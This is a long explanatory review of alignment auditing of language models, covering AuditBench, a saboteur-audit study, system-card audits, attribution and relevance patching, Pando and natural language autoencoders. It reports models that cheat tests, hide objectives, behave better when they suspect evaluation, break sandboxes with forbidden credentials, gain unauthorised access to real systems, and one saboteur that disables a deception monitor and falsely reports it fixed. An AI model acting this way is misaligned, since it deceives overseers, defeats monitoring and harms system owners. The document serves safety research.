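| User sampling, with helper | Has the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with helper | Supplies the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, no helper | As above | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | Supplies conversations that Petri has already held | 30.9% |
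| Honesty steering | Pushes the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is another language model that writes many varied inputs so that the agent doesn't have to. Without the helper, the agent never used text completion in two thirds of the runs where that tool was available. The three best tools are all black-box. User sampling worked especially well on the model that praises Anthropic researchers. When that model wrote users' messages, the users it made up said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the idea of comparing different kinds of users.

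Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five white-box tools. Two of them, honesty steering and another form of steering, add a chosen direction to the model's activations. The others were SAE features, a logit lens that translates activations from a middle layer into words, and activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in plain language. None of the five is an attribution method such as LRP or relevance patching.

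The benefit of the white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target. On document-trained models with the first method of concealment, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On conversation-trained models with the same concealment, they made almost no difference. On models trained with KTO, the agent did three to four percentage points worse with them. Across all tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest, which was conversations followed by KTO. On the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

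SAE features did help in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. For the easiest of these models to audit, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features. Some of those features concerned AI governance and led the agent to ask about policy. Activation oracles did better, with 14 of 16, and two of the black-box tools with a helper reached 15.

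Another model cheated on programming problems by writing code only to pass the tests. The SAE features pointed to programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap: a tool can supply relevant evidence without making the auditor more successful. The people Adebayo and colleagues warned about artefacts had similar difficulty with attribution maps.

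Tools can also create false leads. Models under honesty steering often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. AuditBench can't show how often an agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none, because all 56 models have one and the agent isn't penalised for its nine wrong guesses. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such narrow training leaves a small, readable trace inside a model, and they acknowledge that nobody knows which of their training methods produces models most like future ones.

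### Three saboteurs and two benign models

Another 2026 test did include benign models, and it used Anthropic's actual procedure for auditing new models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the audit would detect a model that was sabotaging the company. They trained three saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal code. When working for Anthropic, these models sometimes deleted data, damaged code or gave unhelpful answers. The researchers call the sabotage overt because they did not train the models to evade an audit.

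An internal version of Petri first held about 2,100 conversations, based on about 700 seed instructions, using the settings of a real audit. Samuel Bowman, who also does this review in the company's real audits, then had two hours to examine the reports and transcripts. He identified all five models correctly, putting the probability that a model was trying to sabotage Anthropic above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

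In one transcript, a user asked a saboteur model to repair a crashing program that monitors AI outputs for signs of deception. The model changed the program so that it no longer checked for anything, then reported that it had fixed the problem. This behavior is easier to interpret than a preference for chocolate.

The automated stage alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. It usually described individual incriminating conversations correctly, but the software lost this information when it combined thousands of conversations into a summary and average scores. All five models occasionally behaved erratically, so a few acts of sabotage barely changed the averages. Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores, including those that scored high for bizarre behaviour.

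The benign models behaved erratically, which made the game harder than a real audit might be. All three saboteurs would have stood out by their scores alone if they had been compared with the released version of Sonnet 4.5. But the saboteurs made little effort to look innocent. Treutlein and colleagues say it would be much harder to catch, with this audit, a model whose only sabotage looked like honest mistakes, or one that recognised the audit and behaved well until it was over.

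### Audits before a release

Anthropic describes its audits in system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. For a June 2026 card, it used reports from employees who tried the model, monitoring of the model's use inside the company, a review of its training data and an automated behavioural audit. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary of the behavioural audit, an investigator model holds 2,300 simulated sessions with the target model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, and a separate model scores the results on about 30 dimensions. The investigator can prefill the target's answers and have it write in roles other than the assistant's, two techniques from the 2025 study.

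In July 2026 Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on this audit. This compares it only with earlier models, since Treutlein and colleagues explain that the scores depend on an arbitrary mixture of deliberately difficult prompts and have no absolute meaning.

Anthropic also uses white-box tools. For Claude Opus 4.6, it tried activation oracles, SAE features and attribution graphs, which trace how a model's internal features contribute to one another and to its output. In June 2026 it reported that its newest model, Mythos 5, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a task, and that interpretability tools indicated the model was aware these actions were transgressive.

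Karvonen, Ong and colleagues give reason for caution about such readings in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026). Their software searched ordinary transcripts for unexpected behaviours, such as a coding mistake, and tested possible causes by editing the prompt and resampling the model's answers. They had another model predict whether particular edits would change the behaviour. Some copies of this predictor saw only the transcript, while others could also use an SAE, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder, the kind of tool that Šekrst and Geld criticise. None of the tools improved the predictions.

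The tools' output usually included both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other, so the predictor had to guess this because they appeared together. Karvonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive until an experiment confirms them. They add that the behaviours in system cards are more complex than the ones they tested and may suit the tools better. But most case studies in the cards don't report how much a careful reader could have learned from the transcript alone.

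Audits also have to account for models that detect they are being tested. In the audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the finding that some kinds of misbehaviour, especially cooperation with misuse, rose modestly, with little effect elsewhere. The model may therefore behave slightly worse in real use than in tests. But the rise could also be a side effect of the suppression, just as cutting a tag out of a picture can make a classifier fail because the cut disturbed something else.

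Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that this model, released in November, was more likely than any other recent Claude model to say it suspected it was being evaluated. In tests that mostly could be solved only by breaking out of a restricted environment, it used forbidden files or credentials in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. This may be a real improvement, but the model may also have behaved better because it suspected a test. Anthropic acknowledges that the suspicion makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. Outside organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation group METR, also tested the model before its release.

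Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims, one of which is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The alignment assessment is part of the evidence for this claim. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2's greater abilities weaken this part of its risk argument but do not change the conclusion.

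Events in the summer of 2026 provided a partial check on the audits. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards. The audits had thus detected the relevant tendencies, but the incidents still happened.

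### Comparing an audit with SpRAy

SpRAy also reduces a large amount of model behaviour to a short list of suspected problems, by clustering relevance maps so that a person can inspect a few from each group. The table compares it with the 2025 game and the procedure that Treutlein and colleagues tested.

| Stage | SpRAy on the horse classifier | Auditing game of 2025 | Saboteur audit of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
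| What is collected? | Relevance maps of existing photographs | Odd answers, training documents, active features | About 2,100 simulated conversations |
| What is grouped? | Maps with relevance in similar places | Behaviours that seem to share a cause | Scores for chosen kinds of misbehaviour, combined into averages |
| Who judges? | A person who looks at examples from each cluster | Teams of auditors | A language model, then a person |
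| What confirms the finding? | Removing the tag and adding it elsewhere | The organisers' records, and switching features off and on | The organisers' records |

Examples of the fault are harder to collect when auditing a language model. SpRAy starts with existing photographs, and the fault appears in them because the classifier uses the tag whenever it is present. A model that sabotages only work for Anthropic looks normal in most conversations, so auditors have to invent a situation in which it will sabotage the work. This is why, in AuditBench, a tool that writes varied prompts helped the auditing agent more than most tools for inspecting the model's internals.

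SpRAy needs no list of possible faults. It clusters similar maps so that a small, unusual group stands out, which is how it exposed the aeroplane padding. By contrast, the behavioural audit scores every conversation for kinds of misbehaviour named in advance and then averages the scores, which hides rare behaviour. Two saboteurs escaped the automated stage for this reason. The score for bizarre behaviour partly compensates, because it can draw attention to a transcript even if nobody predicted what would be strange about it. Conversations would be harder to cluster than maps, because SpRAy relies on where relevance falls in a picture and conversations have no comparable shared layout. A chocolate omelette and an unrelated quirk in a piece of code would probably land in different clusters, although one objective produced both.

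In the 2025 game, the auditors had to make that connection themselves, but the training documents helped them a great deal by stating it in words. The horse photographs contained the tag, but no text explained that the classifier relied on it. The result was easier to judge in the horse case, because a copyright notice is clearly not part of a horse. An auditor who sees a model delete a file has to decide whether it was sabotage, a mistake or what the user wanted. Treutlein and colleagues needed a person to make this judgement, even though a language model did the first round of marking.

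The organisers of an auditing game can check the auditors' answer against the objective they planted. Lapuschkin and colleagues could not make this kind of check on the horse classifier, and Anthropic cannot when it examines a new model, so both depend on interventions, such as editing a photograph, a prompt or a feature. Rewording a prompt can show that a particular phrase caused a bad answer. To show that a single objective causes many bad answers, auditors need an intervention that changes all of them, and they have to guess the objective first.

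## Does attribution help an auditor of language models?

Anthropic's researchers could confirm why their chatbot added chocolate to recipes because they knew which features to switch off. An auditor who doesn't know this has to choose which parts of a large network to test. Attribution might help by ranking the parts, so that the auditor tests only the most promising ones.

### Patching and its shortcuts

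Activation patching tests whether a component of a language model matters by using two prompts that differ in one respect. "After Ben and Anna went to the shop, Ben gave a drink to" should continue with "Anna". If the names change places, it should continue with "Ben". The researcher runs the model on both prompts, then runs the first again but overwrites one component's activation with its value from the second. If $L$ measures how strongly the model prefers "Anna" to "Ben", the effect of component $n$ is

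$$c(n) = L(\text{first prompt, } n \text{ overwritten}) - L(\text{first prompt})$$

Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted a tag into a photograph. Activation patching makes a similar change to a network's internal activations, but it requires a separate run for each component, and a large model has many.

Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the difference between a component's two activations by the gradient:

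$$\hat{c}(n) = (n_{\text{second}} - n_{\text{first}}) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}$$

Suppose one component sends the value 3 to a normalisation layer and another sends 4. The layer divides both by their joint length, $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, and the output is the first result, 0.6. In the second prompt the first component's value is 0, so patching in that value would change the output by −0.6. The gradient is only 0.128, because increasing the first value also increases the length it is divided by. Attribution patching multiplies this gradient by the change in the value, −3, and so estimates a change of −0.384.

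Relevance patching (RelP) uses the same formula as attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. For a component with activation $a$ and relevance $R$, the coefficient $\rho$ satisfies $R = a\rho$. The LRP rule for normalisation treats the length as a constant, so the coefficient here is 1/5 and the estimate is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. This is exact only because the second value is 0. If it were 1, the true effect would be −0.36, while RelP would estimate −0.40 and attribution patching −0.26.

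Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both shortcuts with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about Anna and Ben. The table shows the correlation between each shortcut's estimates and the true effects, where 1 is perfect. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output. MLP layers, unlike attention layers, process each word separately.

| Model | Residual stream: gradient | Residual stream: RelP | Attention: gradient | Attention: RelP | MLP: gradient | MLP: RelP |
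|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
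| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The gains were largest for MLP layers and mostly small for attention. The paper lists the rule that holds attention weights constant, but the researchers did not apply it in this experiment.

The weakest results came from Qwen2-7B, by far the largest model in the test, and companies now audit much larger models. The test also covers only one grammatical task, with a one-word answer and a ready-made second prompt. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that free-form text and cases where nobody knows what the second prompt should be still need testing. An auditor looking for a hidden objective usually faces both.

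### When attribution and patching disagree

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the errors of attribution patching, the gradient shortcut, on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread between the true effects. In GPT-2, one attention head that responds to repeated words ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, so an auditor who followed up only the top 20 would have missed it.

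They trace most of the error to the way later layers respond to the change, and correct it with a second-order term, $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. In the normalisation example this term is −0.207, which moves the estimate from −0.384 to −0.591, close to the true −0.6. If the term is large relative to the first estimate, the first estimate may be unreliable. The ratio here is 0.54. On one model, flagging estimates with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of those that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

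The correction can also increase the error. On the names task with Pythia-410M, it raised the error from 22% to 47% because the change in activation was too large for a single step. Five smaller steps reduced the error to 18%. Zhang and Wang did not include RelP in the comparison, so their results don't show how often RelP makes the same mistakes.

There is an obvious reason to audit reward models, since the objective planted in Anthropic's chatbot was to exploit their errors. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) examined two reward models with a simpler kind of attribution. A reward model's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in its final layer, and each earlier layer adds something to those numbers. The score therefore splits exactly into one share per component, much as LRP conserves relevance.

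For a pair of answers that differed in helpfulness, attribution in one of two reward models gave the largest share, 5.60 points, to the last MLP layer. Activation patching found the largest effect, 30.31 points, in the first MLP layer and almost no effect in the last few. Across all 64 components, the average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.256 for one model and −0.027 for the other.

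Nadaf explains that other paths can compensate for a late layer, but nothing can replace an early one. The way the shares are calculated probably matters too, because they credit a component only for what it adds directly to the final sum. An early layer that works through later layers therefore gets little credit, whereas LRP would pass relevance back to it. The patching test also used only one pair of answers for each quality, such as safety or correctness. The result is a good reason not to treat direct shares as causes, but it isn't evidence against RelP.

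### Pando: 720 models with a planted rule

Accurate estimates of a component's effect are useful to an auditor only if they improve the auditor's conclusions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do. An auditor with a white-box tool might succeed only because the model would have revealed the answer in conversation anyway, so the researchers controlled how truthfully each model explained itself.

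They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, to make yes-or-no decisions. In one scenario, the model reads a description of a car and decides whether to buy it. In another it chooses films, and in the third it judges whether a request to an AI system violates a policy. Every description contains ten named fields, such as brand, colour, price and horsepower for a car. Five fields are numbers and five have two possible values.

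Each copy learned a randomly generated decision tree that used between one and four of the fields. For example, a tree with two fields might accept any new car but accept a used one only below a certain price. To stop the models from relying on the wording, the researchers trained them on about 1,000 sentence patterns and tested them on another. They kept only the models that followed their tree in more than 95% of cases.

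A third of the models also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, for example "yes, because oversight = Low and risk > 70". Another third learned to give confident explanations based on a different tree that shared no fields with the real one. The rest learned only the decisions.

The auditor was a pair of language models, given ten descriptions with the audited model's decisions and the output of at most one tool. GPT-5.1 worked out a rule from these, and GPT-4.1 applied it to 90 new descriptions. The table shows the percentage of predictions that matched the audited model's decisions. The last column shows a score for how well the auditor named the fields in the rule, which both missed and wrongly named fields lower.

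| What the auditor received besides the ten examples | No explanation | Truthful explanation | Misleading explanation | Naming the fields, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
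| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |

The researchers prompted an explanation by prefilling the model's answer with "yes, because" or "no, because". These explanations helped the auditor more than any white-box tool when the models had learned to explain themselves truthfully, but left it slightly worse off than with no explanation when they had learned to mislead. Without explanations, an auditor using RelP beat one given only the examples by 4.7 points in accuracy and 16.8 points in naming the fields. The accuracy figures have a margin of about two points either way, and none of the last three tools reliably improved on the examples alone.

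The researchers used RelP's LRP rules to score the words of each description and added up the scores for each field, which gave the auditor something close to a relevance map with ten areas. They did not use RelP to rank internal components, and they did no patching.

The gain in accuracy was small because knowing the fields doesn't reveal the whole rule. A tree with four fields has 15 decision points, each of which can have its own threshold, and ten examples are too few to work them out. With four fields, RelP identified the right ones much better than the examples alone did (56.7 against 34.0), but accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%. RelP helped most when examples were scarce. With three examples instead of ten, it improved accuracy by about ten points when the models gave no explanation or a misleading one.

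A simple program that didn't use the models' internals came close to RelP. It generated random decision trees, kept those that fitted the ten examples and combined their votes. It reached 77.1% on models without explanations and 78.5% on those with misleading ones, where RelP reached 78.7%. The program was designed for rules that are decision trees, an advantage that auditors of real models don't have. But some of RelP's benefit may have come from compensating for GPT-5.1's difficulty in drawing conclusions from the ten examples.

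Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add for a perfect auditor. Let $D$ be the ten examples, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new description and $Y$ the model's decision about it. The gain in the best possible accuracy is at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

Here $I$ measures how much the tool's output reveals about the decision beyond what the auditor already has. If it reveals nothing more, the gain is zero. A real auditor might still benefit from a tool that presents the same information more clearly.

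### Why RelP helped and other tools didn't

To find out what the tools were measuring, the researchers calculated, for 80 of the car models, how much of the variation in each tool's scores came from different sources. The field a score belonged to, such as "brand" or "colour", explained 47% of the variation for the logit lens and 3% for RelP. Whether the model's rule used that field explained a further 2% for the logit lens, 56% for RelP, 19% for plain gradients and 0.1% for SAE features chosen by gradient.

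The logit lens therefore mostly reflected that the text was about brands and prices, regardless of how the model used them. Clark and colleagues made a similar criticism of relevance maps of watermarks. RelP did much better in Pando, but the conditions were favourable because every description had the same ten fields, so no field stood out as a logo does on a photograph of a cat.

The SAEs and the circuit-tracing tool were at a disadvantage because they were ready-made for Gemma and not trained on the 720 fine-tuned copies, so they may have had no feature for a rule planted later. The circuit-tracing output was also so long that the researchers had to cut it to about 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) before GPT-5.1 could read it.

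Zhong and colleagues then gave the problem to an automated research agent, which tried 78 variations in about 25 hours. It started from gradients and the model's own explanations, and gained most by adding RelP, testing candidate rules with a program and presenting the results more compactly. Its best version reached 82.7% on the car models, compared with 80.7% for RelP alone. The agent found no new kind of useful signal, and discarded more than 45 attempts, including ones that used SAE features and attention weights.

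### Ten fields are closer to a watermark than to an objective

Like the source tag on the horse photographs, a field in Pando is a visible part of the input, and the model's decision depends on it in a fixed way. The auditor has to find out which of ten fields matter, and attribution methods are designed to answer this kind of question.

The policy scenario is closest to a safety audit. Its fields include whether oversight is high or low and whether logging is on, so a planted rule can make the model's judgement depend on whether anyone is watching. RelP could point an auditor to that dependence even if the model gave other reasons for its decisions. But the auditor would already have descriptions with labelled fields, covering both high and low oversight, whereas much of the difficulty in AuditBench was finding a prompt that made the model misbehave.

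The chatbot that put chocolate in sushi is a harder case. The user's request doesn't mention reward models, so a relevance map of the request can't highlight them. Attribution to internal features could help if one of those features represents the errors of reward models and somebody recognises it.

The misleading explanations are also only a partial model of concealment, because the models had learned to give the wrong reasons in text but were not rewarded in training for making their internal computations hard to read. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that success on Pando doesn't guarantee success on harder audits. They consider the failures more informative, since a tool that can't find one relevant field among ten is unlikely to find a hidden objective. That inference is reasonable for SAEs and the logit lens as auditors commonly use them, but less so for tools trained on the model being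 audited.

### Attribution graphs

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) uses an attribution graph to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed a feature for Texas becoming active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

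The features in the graph belong to a substitute network, trained to imitate parts of the original in a more readable form. Šekrst and Geld point out that a graph is therefore primarily an explanation of the substitute. The intervention reduces this problem because the answer "Sacramento" came from the original model. Šekrst and Geld also note that a graph takes a lot of human work for every prompt.

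Lindsey and colleagues also drew attribution graphs for a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that pursued high scores from reward models and would not disclose this. Features related to reward-model errors were active when the model wrote as the assistant, even in conversations unrelated to those errors. This case is closer to a hidden objective than anything in Pando, because the graph traces the model's answers to something it had learned that the user had not mentioned.

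However, the researchers knew which objective to look for. The study shows that a hidden objective can leave traces in an attribution graph, but not how often an uninformed auditor would recognise them. Pando tested an uninformed auditor on a much simpler problem and found no benefit from circuit tracing. The two results are compatible because Lindsey and colleagues read their graphs carefully and checked them by intervention, whereas Pando's auditor, GPT-5.1, received a long list of contributions and could not run experiments.

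### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Reading a graph or list of features depends on the labels that people or language models have given the features. A common way to score a label is to test how well it predicts the feature's activity on other texts.

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested relevance maps by replacing a network's weights with random numbers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on SAEs, training them on language models with random weights and scoring the features automatically. The features scored about as well as those from trained models, even though the random models had learned nothing about language.

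One likely reason is that a random network still passes on information about the words it receives. A feature can respond reliably to one word, and so get a good label, without being part of any learned computation. Šekrst and Geld add that SAE training rewards only the reconstruction of activations from a few active features, so it can succeed even if nobody can interpret those features.

The result means that a readable label is poor evidence that the model learned or uses the feature, just as a recognisable bird on a relevance map was poor evidence that the network recognised its outline. It doesn't show that SAEs find nothing in trained models. In the chocolate case, switching the features off and on changed the recipe, which supports the explanation more strongly than any label could.

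### Describing activations in sentences

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) explain a language model's activations in ordinary English instead of labelled features, and they need no human labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced them in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. NLAs don't score contributions, so they aren't an attribution method, but auditors might use them for the same purpose.

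An NLA consists of two adapted copies of the model under examination. The verbaliser receives an activation in the place where the model would normally receive a word, and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor reads the description and tries to recover the activation. If $h$ is the original activation and $\hat{h}$ the reconstruction, training reduces the squared distance

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$$

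The verbaliser learns by trial and error and is rewarded for accurate reconstructions. This objective doesn't require readable English, so the researchers first train the verbaliser on summaries written by Claude and penalise it for drifting from that style. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

The method has had some success in audits. An auditing agent with an NLA identified the root cause of the behaviour of Anthropic's reward-seeking chatbot without seeing its training data. In the 2025 game, the human team without the training data had failed to do this. In another case, descriptions of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the model mistook an English-speaking user for a Russian. The researchers followed this up and found training examples with translated prompts but untranslated answers.

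Šekrst and Geld do not dispute these findings, but they object that a good reconstruction shows only that the description identifies the activation, not that it explains what the activation does. They imagine a description with two parts: that the state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation, in which case the second could be false or missing without making the reconstruction worse.

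They compare this with the horse classifier, whose correct answers did not show that it relied on a source tag. Likewise, an accurate reconstruction confirms the result but does not show how the model produced it. They exaggerate in saying that the tag made the classifier almost perfect, since only a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag. But the comparison only requires that correct answers can have the wrong cause.

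The developers removed individual claims from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims did more damage than removing false ones, which suggests that reconstruction depends partly on whether the claims are true. But removing false claims related to the text did more damage than removing unrelated false ones, as one would expect if a claim only has to be roughly right to help. The pattern was noisy, the claims were all about the input text, and the rate of invented details did not fall during training.

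Editing a description can also change the model's behaviour. In one test, the developers took a description in which even numbers earned a reward and changed "rewarded" to "penalized". They reconstructed the activation from each version and added the difference to the model's internal state, and the model's answers changed accordingly. The developers take this as evidence that the description revealed a belief. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit might work like an extra instruction in the prompt. They say the state affects the choice but could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers.

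The developers had conceded much of this before the critique appeared. They acknowledge that NLAs produce made-up details and that claims about the model's own processing are harder to check than claims about the text. They recommend looking for recurring themes in the descriptions, treating them as hypotheses and confirming these by other methods, as they did in their case studies. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for a wider audience, is worded less cautiously and describes activations as encoding "Claude's thoughts".

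Šekrst and Geld accept the advice but argue that it fails where auditors need it most, because when a model may have a hidden objective, nobody has an independent record of that objective to check the description against. That seems too pessimistic. An auditor who reads that a model is pursuing high scores can still test the claim by giving the model new information about what graders reward. The test is difficult if the model recognises it, but a false description could fail it.

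In their own, broadly similar proposal, an auditor would edit the part of the description that states a purpose and see whether the reconstructed activation changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score doesn't support the stated purpose, and the auditor should mark that purpose as unverified. If it does, the auditor can add the difference to the model's internal state and check whether the behaviour changes as the description predicts.

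## Did alignment auditing grow out of explainable AI?

RelP brings the rules of LRP to language models, and in Pando it helped the auditor more than any other white-box tool. LRP's rules are therefore useful for auditing language models, but that doesn't show that the people who invented alignment audits learned anything from the people who searched for Clever Hans predictors. To find that out, we have to look at each group's goals, funding, citations and collaborators.

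### What the Clever Hans researchers wanted

Lapuschkin and colleagues wanted to add "a voice of caution" to the excitement about machine intelligence, after networks had beaten people at Go and at many Atari games. They were also writing for scientists, many of whom still used simple linear models because they could learn something from the weights. They hoped that analyses like theirs would eventually help confirm that AI systems are trustworthy, fair and accountable. They cited the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, as one regulation that might require this.

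Their appendix lists three uses for explanations. People who know what a decision should depend on can judge whether a model is sound. People who already trust a model can learn from it, as biologists might learn from a gene classifier which sequence patterns matter. And people who can't make sense of the explanations can still use them to notice erratic behaviour. An alignment auditor would recognise the first and third uses, but the second is for learning from a model rather than checking it.

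The Clever Hans paper cites AI safety research. Its example of the agent that circled in a lagoon comes from a 2016 article by Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who were then at OpenAI and later helped to found Anthropic. It also cites *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), whose first author, Jan Leike, co-wrote Anthropic's 2025 auditing paper. This is the opposite of the citation pattern we would expect if safety researchers had taken the idea from the Clever Hans paper. The comparison takes up one paragraph and doesn't lead to a proposal to search models for hidden goals. The paper also cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of very advanced AI, but only in a list of works on what intelligence is.

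Six years later, the Berlin group's concerns were much the same. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) name medical imaging, autonomous driving and industrial quality control as fields where hidden reliance on a spurious cue could do harm, and they cite the OECD's AI principles, which call for transparency. Their follicle images come from a test of whether chemicals damage the developing eggs of rats, and they designed CFKD for laboratories that must follow official rules on good practice. They compare their work with research on data augmentation, robustness across groups, model repair with explanations, and counterfactual examples, but not with language model auditing, although Anthropic had published its auditing paper seven months earlier.

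The acknowledgements show a similar difference:

| Paper | Aim | Supporters named |
|---|---|---|
| Bender and colleagues | Remove spurious cues from image classifiers | German research ministry, a joint laboratory of TU Berlin and the chemical company BASF, Korean government |
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | Find the components that matter in a language model | German research ministry, MATS |
| Zhong and colleagues | Test white-box tools for alignment auditing | US National Institute of Standards and Technology, UK AI Security Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Jane Street, Amazon, Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship, MATS |

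MATS, the ML Alignment and Theory Scholars programme, trains people to do alignment research. The table suggests who expected to use the results. BASF needs software it can defend to a regulator, while an organisation such as the UK AI Security Institute wants to know what advanced models might do. However, funding doesn't determine what researchers think, and some of these supporters, such as Amazon, pay for many kinds of research.

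### Audits for certificates

Some of the Berlin researchers did take up auditing, under that name. In October 2020 Fraunhofer HHI, where Lapuschkin and his co-author Wojciech Samek worked, held a workshop on auditing AI systems with Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the association of the TÜV companies, which inspect vehicles and industrial equipment. When the results appeared, Fraunhofer HHI (2021) said that nobody could sufficiently trace the decisions of deep learning systems, and that safety-critical uses required an auditing process and certification.

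Berghoff, Biggio and colleagues (2021) wrote up the discussion in *Towards Auditable AI Systems*. Samek is one of the 22 authors and one of the three contacts. The law already requires guarantees and regular audits for conventional products such as aircraft control software, so the group asked which of those procedures would work for neural networks and what was missing. They argued that an audit should cover all five stages of a network's life: planning, data, training, evaluation and operation. They measured risk as the severity of a failure multiplied by its probability. They also warned that good average performance can hide poor performance for some people, such as black patients in skin cancer detection.

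Berghoff and colleagues use "safety" in the engineering sense, meaning that a system doesn't fail in dangerous ways, and the failures they had in mind were accidents and attacks by outsiders. Their summary lists seven aspects of auditing, including explaining black-box models, but none concerns a system that pursues a goal of its own and hides it. Backdoors come closest, because a poisoned network behaves normally until somebody shows it the trigger, but the secret aim is the attacker's rather than the network's.

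The project continued with Fraunhofer HHI's *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (2022), which had contributors from Siemens, Microsoft and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. BSI reports that a second workshop produced a "Certification Readiness Matrix" for comparing how auditable different uses of AI are and how this changes over time. Explainable AI therefore helped produce a form of auditing, but one that leads towards technical standards and certificates. This kind of auditing is at most loosely related to Anthropic's auditing game, since they share only the word "auditing" and a general concern. The shared word is weak evidence by itself, because engineers and accountants did audits long before neural networks were audited.

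### The safety researchers' own path

The idea of auditing a model for a dangerous goal appeared in the safety community slightly before the Berlin workshop. In 2019 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who later joined Anthropic, published an account of the views of Chris Olah, who was studying the insides of neural networks at OpenAI. According to Hubinger, Olah hoped developers could examine a trained system with interpretability tools before releasing it. If it had learned a dangerous stand-in for the intended goal, they could discard it and try again. This would work only if the system wasn't actively deceiving the tools.

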